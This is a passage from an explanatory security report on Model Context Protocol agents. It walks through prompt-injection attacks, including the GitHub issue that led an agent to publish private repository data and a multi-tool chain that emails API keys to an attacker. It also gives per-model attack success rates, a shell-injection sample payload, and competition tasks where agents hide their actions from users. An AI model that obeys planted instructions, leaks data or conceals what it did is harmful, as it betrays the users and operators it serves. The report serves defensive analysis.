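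- **Sessions that cross routes.** Guan set up one route that denied all tool calls and another that allowed them. A client could open a session on the first route and continue it on the second. The gateway then applied the permissive rules but sent the calls to the restricted server.

Guan found the last two flaws, and version 1.4.0 fixed both. The session flaw can't occur under the July 2026 revision, which has no protocol sessions, but many clients still use older versions.

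With the fix for long requests, a rule that needs the whole body fails to run if the request is too long. If the rule is meant to deny certain requests, this failure doesn't block them. The project therefore recommends rules that state what a request must satisfy, because the gateway rejects the request if such a rule fails. Since version 1.6, agentgateway also refuses MCP requests that exceed its size limit.

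### Central enforcement and the NSA's caution

The NSA advises organisations to be careful with MCP-aware security proxies, especially for sensitive data. It describes them as limited and "still maturing", though they may offer partial protection.

The main argument for a gateway is consistency. Brett points out that building security into each server duplicates work and adds complexity, and Narajala and Habler list consistent enforcement among the advantages of an API gateway. Both papers appeared about a year before the NSA published its guidance, so they don't address the agency's concern about maturity. A mistake in a gateway can also affect all the servers behind it. The long-request flaw, for example, could defeat a content rule for every server the rule was meant to protect.

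The NSA is cautious in its advice on inspecting tool output for hidden instructions, the least proven part of a gateway's work. Checking tokens, limiting requests and restricting access by tool name are closer to what web proxies have done for years. A company has good reason to centralise those tasks now and to treat content inspection as an extra filter that will miss some attacks. Servers with sensitive data should still check permissions themselves, so that a flaw in the gateway doesn't expose them all.

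## Attacks these defences do not stop

Some attacks pass every check described so far. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report. The agent then follows them using genuine tools and valid credentials. Other attacks exploit programming mistakes in an honest developer's server, or come from a provider that gives its real identity but misuses the data it receives.

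### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used GitHub's own MCP server to leak private data. Developers keep their code on GitHub in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an *issue*, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The attack worked like this:

1. A user connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's server. The connection covered a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories.
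2. The attacker posted an issue on the Pacman repository. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes its text, which complained that the project's author was not widely recognised. To fix this, it asked the reader to go through the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories and add a chapter about the author.
3. The user asked Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
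4. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied information from them into a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code, on the Pacman repository.
5. The pull request was public, so the attacker could read it.

The agent published the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Invariant Labs had set up the account and its contents for the demonstration.

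Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user could have stopped the attack. But the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

### Why every check passes

Suppose the user's company had applied all the defences from the previous sections:

| Check | Why the attack passes |
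|---|---|
| Registry | GitHub publishes the server under its own name, and an administrator would have good reason to approve it |
| Trust score | A well-known company maintains the server, and the attack doesn't use a reported flaw |
| Scan of descriptions | GitHub's tool descriptions contain no hidden instructions |
| Signature | GitHub's key signed the definitions |
| Pinning | The definitions are the ones the company approved |
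| Authentication | The agent presents a valid token for the right user |
| Permissions | The token allows the agent to read private repositories and write to public ones |

In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora concedes that a list of approved tools would let the whole attack through. Arora's own security project, Herkos, would add only a signed record of what happened.

A gateway that inspects tool results has a better chance of stopping the attack, because it can scan the issue before the model reads it. But the planted text looks like a clumsy request for better documentation, and Invariant Labs says many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss it.

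The permissions were the real weakness. The user's request required only read access to one public repository, whereas the NSA describes users of GitHub's server as granting blanket access to read and write across public and private repositories. Any of these limits would have reduced the harm:

| Narrower permission | Effect on the attack | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A token for the Pacman repository only | The agent can't reach the private data | Help with other repositories |
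| Read-only access | The agent can't publish anything through GitHub | Help with writing code or answering issues |
| One repository per session | After reading the issue, the agent can't open a private repository | Tasks that involve several repositories |

Formal's *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks* favours the first kind of limit, and points out that the user chooses which repositories a token covers. Invariant Labs objects that token permissions are often too rigid and restrict what an agent can do. It prefers the third kind, and published a rule that compares the repository in each call with those in earlier calls and blocks any change. The agent can then work on any repository, but only one per session. As with ETDI's checks on chains of calls, the host or gateway has to decide when a new session begins.

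### What GitHub changed

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem alone by patching its server, because the server's code worked correctly. GitHub has nevertheless added several protections.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would block secrets such as access tokens in tool calls that involve public repositories. This protects credentials, but a credential scanner wouldn't flag other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

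In December, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would remove invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests. The planted issue was in plain, visible English, so this filtering wouldn't have helped either.

GitHub's optional *lockdown mode*, announced at the same time, would have kept the agent from seeing the attacker's issue, because in public repositories it hides text written by anyone who doesn't have permission to change the code. But it also hides genuine bug reports written by outsiders. GitHub gives sorting new issues as an example of a workflow that lockdown mode protects, but in a popular public project outsiders may write most of those issues. A trusted contributor could also copy an attacker's text into a comment, where the agent would see it.

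Lockdown mode has also had a flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describe a version that ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials when it served several users over HTTP.

### Chains of harmless tools

The GitHub attack used a single server. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied attacks that combine tools from several honest servers. In their main example, a user asks an agent for social media posts about a security conference. One post tells any AI assistant that reads it to perform a "routine diagnostic". The attack then has three stages:

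1. **Ingestion.** A search tool brings the post into the model's context.
2. **Collection.** A file tool reads the user's MCP settings, which contain API keys.
3. **Disclosure.** An email tool sends the settings to the attacker.

Each tool does exactly what its description says. The attacker doesn't need to control a server or know how the victim has set up the agent.

To measure how common suitable tools are, Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools. A language model and human reviewers picked out tools that seemed capable of at least one stage of the attack. The researchers then ran those tools and confirmed 1,062, or 8.7% of the total. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, with some overlap. The true share may be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain.

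These 1,062 tools aren't defective. An email tool, for example, has to send email. A registry that rejected them all would make agents much less useful. Only two could perform all three stages alone, so the danger usually comes from combinations of tools, which a review of one tool at a time doesn't examine.

Zhao and colleagues built ten chains from popular tools and ran each one ten times in Cursor, with automatic approval switched on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The most successful chain worked eight times. The one that never worked fetched a web page, read a work plan and tried to leak it through the name of a folder in a music collection. The researchers suggest that attacks succeed more often when the tools fit together naturally.

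They also tried one chain, which fetched a page, read a file and sent an email, with different models. They used five clients, three wordings of the attack and five runs of each combination. Adding up their results gives:

| Model | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
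| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |

The client affected the results for some models. Nine of the 12 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 came in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models with no successful attacks in 75 attempts are encouraging, but their true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. The researchers also didn't adapt their three wordings to each model.

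A person who approved every call could interrupt such a chain. However, according to Anthropic usage figures cited by Zhao and colleagues, about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let the agent run without approvals.

Attackers may also have goals other than stealing data. Zhao and colleagues describe, but did not measure, an attack in which text in a chat channel leads the agent to add a command to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. The attacker would then keep access after the conversation ended. Filters on outgoing data also have limits, because a chain of tools can include some that encode, compress or split the data before sending it, as Shen and colleagues point out.

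### Flaws in ordinary server code

An attacker may not need to manipulate the model if the server has a programming mistake. InfoQ reports that researchers disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities in MCP software in the first 60 days of 2026. In 13 of them, the software passed unchecked input to a command shell or a code interpreter. Six affected tools for building and managing MCP servers.

This invented example shows the more common mistake. A tool looks up a username by running another program:

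```python
# Unsafe: a shell interprets the whole line
subprocess.run(f"lookup {username}", shell=True)

# Safer: the program receives the username as a single value
subprocess.run(["lookup", username])
```

If an attacker supplies the username `ana; rm -r reports`, the shell in the first version treats the semicolon as the end of a command, so it looks up Ana and then deletes the `reports` folder. In the second version, the program treats the whole string as a username and finds no match. This version should still check its input, because the program may treat a value that begins with a dash as an option.

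The tool's schema requires only that a username be a string, so the malicious value is valid. The signature and the pin are valid too, because the attack doesn't change the tool's definition. A gateway could reject usernames that contain semicolons, but it would need a rule for every such parameter on every server.

InfoQ instead recommends an automated check that runs when a developer submits new code and blocks it if it passes tool input to a shell. InfoQ's sample rules cover only common forms of this mistake. They run on Semgrep, which raised many false alarms in Zha and colleagues' test, though narrower rules may raise fewer.

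Flaws in management tools can be worse, because these tools control which servers an agent uses. MCPJam Inspector, a program for testing servers, let other computers install any MCP server on it without a login. In Dive MCP Host, a specially written link could add a malicious configuration to the user's application. The NSA describes an earlier flaw in MCP Inspector, another testing program, that let attackers run code on the developer's machine until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

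A gateway doesn't protect programs that can be reached without going through it. InfoQ describes a team whose own testing program was open to the internal network without authentication. Nobody had noticed this before, and fixing it took twenty minutes. Developers' computers often hold source code and the credentials for releasing software, so InfoQ recommends requiring a login for every management tool and putting these tools on a separate network.

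### A server that leaked its own token

A flaw in Microsoft's Azure MCP Server, CVE-2026-26118, could expose the server's own credential. Some of the server's tools expect an identifier for a resource in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26118* (2026), an attacker who could interact with the agent could supply a web address instead. The server then sent a request to that address and might include its *managed identity* token, which it uses to prove its identity to Azure services. If it did, the attacker could capture the token by recording the request.

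Checking the caller would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker needed only ordinary access to the agent. Keeping credentials in a gateway would not have helped either, because the server sent its own token. Limiting outgoing connections would have worked, because the server had no reason to contact an unknown website.

Microsoft rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10 and released a fix on 10 March 2026. At the time, it knew of no attacks. The stolen token gave the attacker only the permissions of that server's identity, not control over the customer's whole Azure account, so the damage depended on how much access the customer had given the server.

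### A genuine provider that misuses data

A provider can pass an identity check, sign an accurate description of its tool and still be dishonest. Suppose a company offers a translation tool and secretly keeps a copy of every contract it translates. The agent sends the contracts because the user asked for translations. The tool's description contains no hidden instructions, and the copying happens on the provider's computers, where a customer's gateway can't detect it.

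Embrace The Red's *MCP* concludes that users have to trust any server they connect to, and recommends an official server, such as GitHub's own, over a stranger's copy. Using an official server lowers the risk of a dishonest provider, but it wouldn't have stopped the GitHub attack, which used GitHub's official server.

More generally, an agent with valid credentials can pass all of these checks while acting against its operator's wishes, because the checks verify its permissions but not its reasons for acting.

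### Where existing products leave gaps

*MCP-DPT* sorts 49 attacks by where someone could stop them. It divides the system into six layers: the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network connection and the registry. Each attack has a primary defence layer, which is the earliest point where somebody has enough information and authority to block it. A secondary layer limits the damage if the primary one fails. For a rug pull, the primary layer is the registry, because it reviews the tool before approval, and the secondary layer is the host, because the malicious behaviour may appear only when the tool runs.

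The researchers then compared 13 defence products with the list and found most protection close to the tools, in scanners and runtime monitors. At the network layer, ten of the 13 products cover none of the attacks, and the best product covers half of them. At the host layer, the best covers 38%.

The gap at the host is more serious than the network gap. The host handles the user's request, the planted text and the agent's next call, so it is well placed to detect a mismatch among them. None of the 13 products covers control-flow hijacking, the paper's term for an attacker redirecting the agent's sequence of tool calls. The network gap partly reflects the researchers' choice of products, because MCP already relies on standard web encryption to prevent outsiders from reading or changing messages.

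The paper also lists registries and the software supply chain as poorly covered, but its tables are inconsistent on this. The product ToolHive covers all the registry attacks in one table and none in another. The two tables also differ on some host and network figures, though both show low coverage there.

"Coverage" is a generous measure because the researchers judged whether a product's design could address an attack and did not test whether it does. For example, they count Cisco's scanner as covering tool poisoning, although its text patterns did no better than chance in King and colleagues' experiment.

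### What other protections add

Four other kinds of protection limit what an attacker can do after the usual checks have passed. None of them helps against every attack in this section:

| Attack | Sandboxing | Limits on outgoing traffic | Separating private data from untrusted text | Tracking where data came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Private file emailed to an attacker | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
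| Commands injected into a server | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Azure token leak | No | Yes | No | No |
| Dishonest remote provider | No | No | Partly | Partly |

**Sandboxing** restricts which files, programs and networks a tool can reach. The NSA recommends treating every tool call as potentially high-risk and isolating tools with features built into the operating system, such as AppArmor on Linux. If an attacker injects a command into a sandboxed server, the command can damage only what the server can reach. A file tool that can open only one project folder can't read the user's MCP settings. But a sandbox would not stop the GitHub attack, because every harmful action in it was a permitted request to GitHub.

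**Limits on outgoing traffic** let a server contact only approved addresses. They would have blocked the request in the Azure attack, and they make it harder to send out data stolen through an injected command. They fail when the attacker uses an approved service. In the GitHub attack, the private data and the public pull request both went through GitHub. An email tool has the same weakness because it has to reach the mail service to work.

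The limits also need upkeep. InfoQ notes that a server stops working properly when it needs a new outside service that nobody has added to its list of allowed destinations. The article's sample configuration allows encrypted connections to the whole internal network, so an attacker who took over the server could still try other internal systems. A company would need a tighter list to prevent that.

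**Separating private data from untrusted text** deals with the GitHub attack more directly. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. The NSA suggests grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, so that tools for public data stay apart from those that handle more sensitive data, such as health records.

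A software company could use one agent to read public issues and another to work on private code. This separation weakens if the first agent passes a summary to the second, because instructions planted in an issue may survive in the summary. The NSA therefore advises treating the output of each tool or model as untrusted input to the next step.

**Tracking where data came from** could let one agent do both jobs. The software around the model labels each piece of data with its source and sensitivity, and checks the labels before a tool sends anything out. In the GitHub attack, text from the private repositories would carry the label "private". The software would block it from going into a public pull request, without needing to determine whether the planted issue was malicious.

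A model mixes everything in its context, and the software can't reliably tell which inputs influenced a sentence. The safe rule is to give the model's output the labels of every input in the context. But under this rule, once the agent has read a single private file, everything it writes counts as private, so it can't post even a harmless "thank you" on a public issue. A company could clear the context between tasks or ask a person to approve exceptions.

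MCIP-Guardian, one of the 13 products in *MCP-DPT*, is more flexible. It records who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is and under what conditions it moves. A trained safety model then checks whether the transfer suits the situation. This could allow the "thank you" and block the salary, but it brings back the risk that the model is wrong. Neither approach can follow data inside a remote server, so neither would detect the copied contracts or the leaked Azure token.

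### How well models resist injection in 2026

Invariant Labs' attack worked on Claude Opus 4, a leading model in May 2025. If newer models ignored planted instructions, much of this problem would disappear.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker has to make the agent mark an important message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attacker also had to make the agent's final answer hide what had happened.

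Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies.

Even a 0.5% success rate matters because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would give a 39% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. In the competition, successes accumulated at a steady rate as people made more attempts.

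The competition was also easier for attackers than real life in some ways. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They didn't test multi-turn attacks.

Later models have done better. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

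Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Test results are therefore more useful to a company if they come from a setting like its own and include the success rate after many attempts.

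Fixed tests also become outdated as attackers find new methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bug bounty, with large prizes, for attacks on agent products in commercial use. The bounty is closer to the risk that companies face, because those products include the software around the model as well as the model itself.

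### How narrow can permissions be?

One view is that little risk remains once permissions are narrow. The GitHub case supports this, because the agent didn't need private data to list the open issues the user wanted. Narrow permissions can also make an agent cheaper to run. GitHub lets users load individual tools instead of whole groups, and found that loading three to ten of the most-used tools cut the context taken up by tool definitions by about 60% to 90%. Loading only read-only tools also prevents the agent from publishing through that server.

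One objection to narrow permissions is that useful agents need broad ones. Invariant Labs makes this argument about access tokens, and it is stronger when an agent handles many different tasks. A user who connects GitHub once may ask for a list of issues in the morning and a new feature in the afternoon. A single set of permissions has to cover both tasks, so it is broader than either one requires.

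Setting permissions separately for each task would solve part of this problem, but someone has to know in advance what the task requires. Suppose the user asks the agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported in a public project, and the cause lies in a private library. The agent has to read the stranger's report, open the private code and publish a fix. The task requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so no permission setting can remove one without preventing the work.

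The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many tasks are like the bug fix and how many are like the list of issues, which neither Invariant Labs nor Zhao and colleagues measured. A company can reduce its risk without knowing the answer by giving agents narrow permissions by default and widening them for particular tasks. When a task needs all three parts, a person can review the one step that makes information public. A reviewer who sees one pull request is more likely to notice a salary in it than someone who has already clicked through thirty requests to read files.
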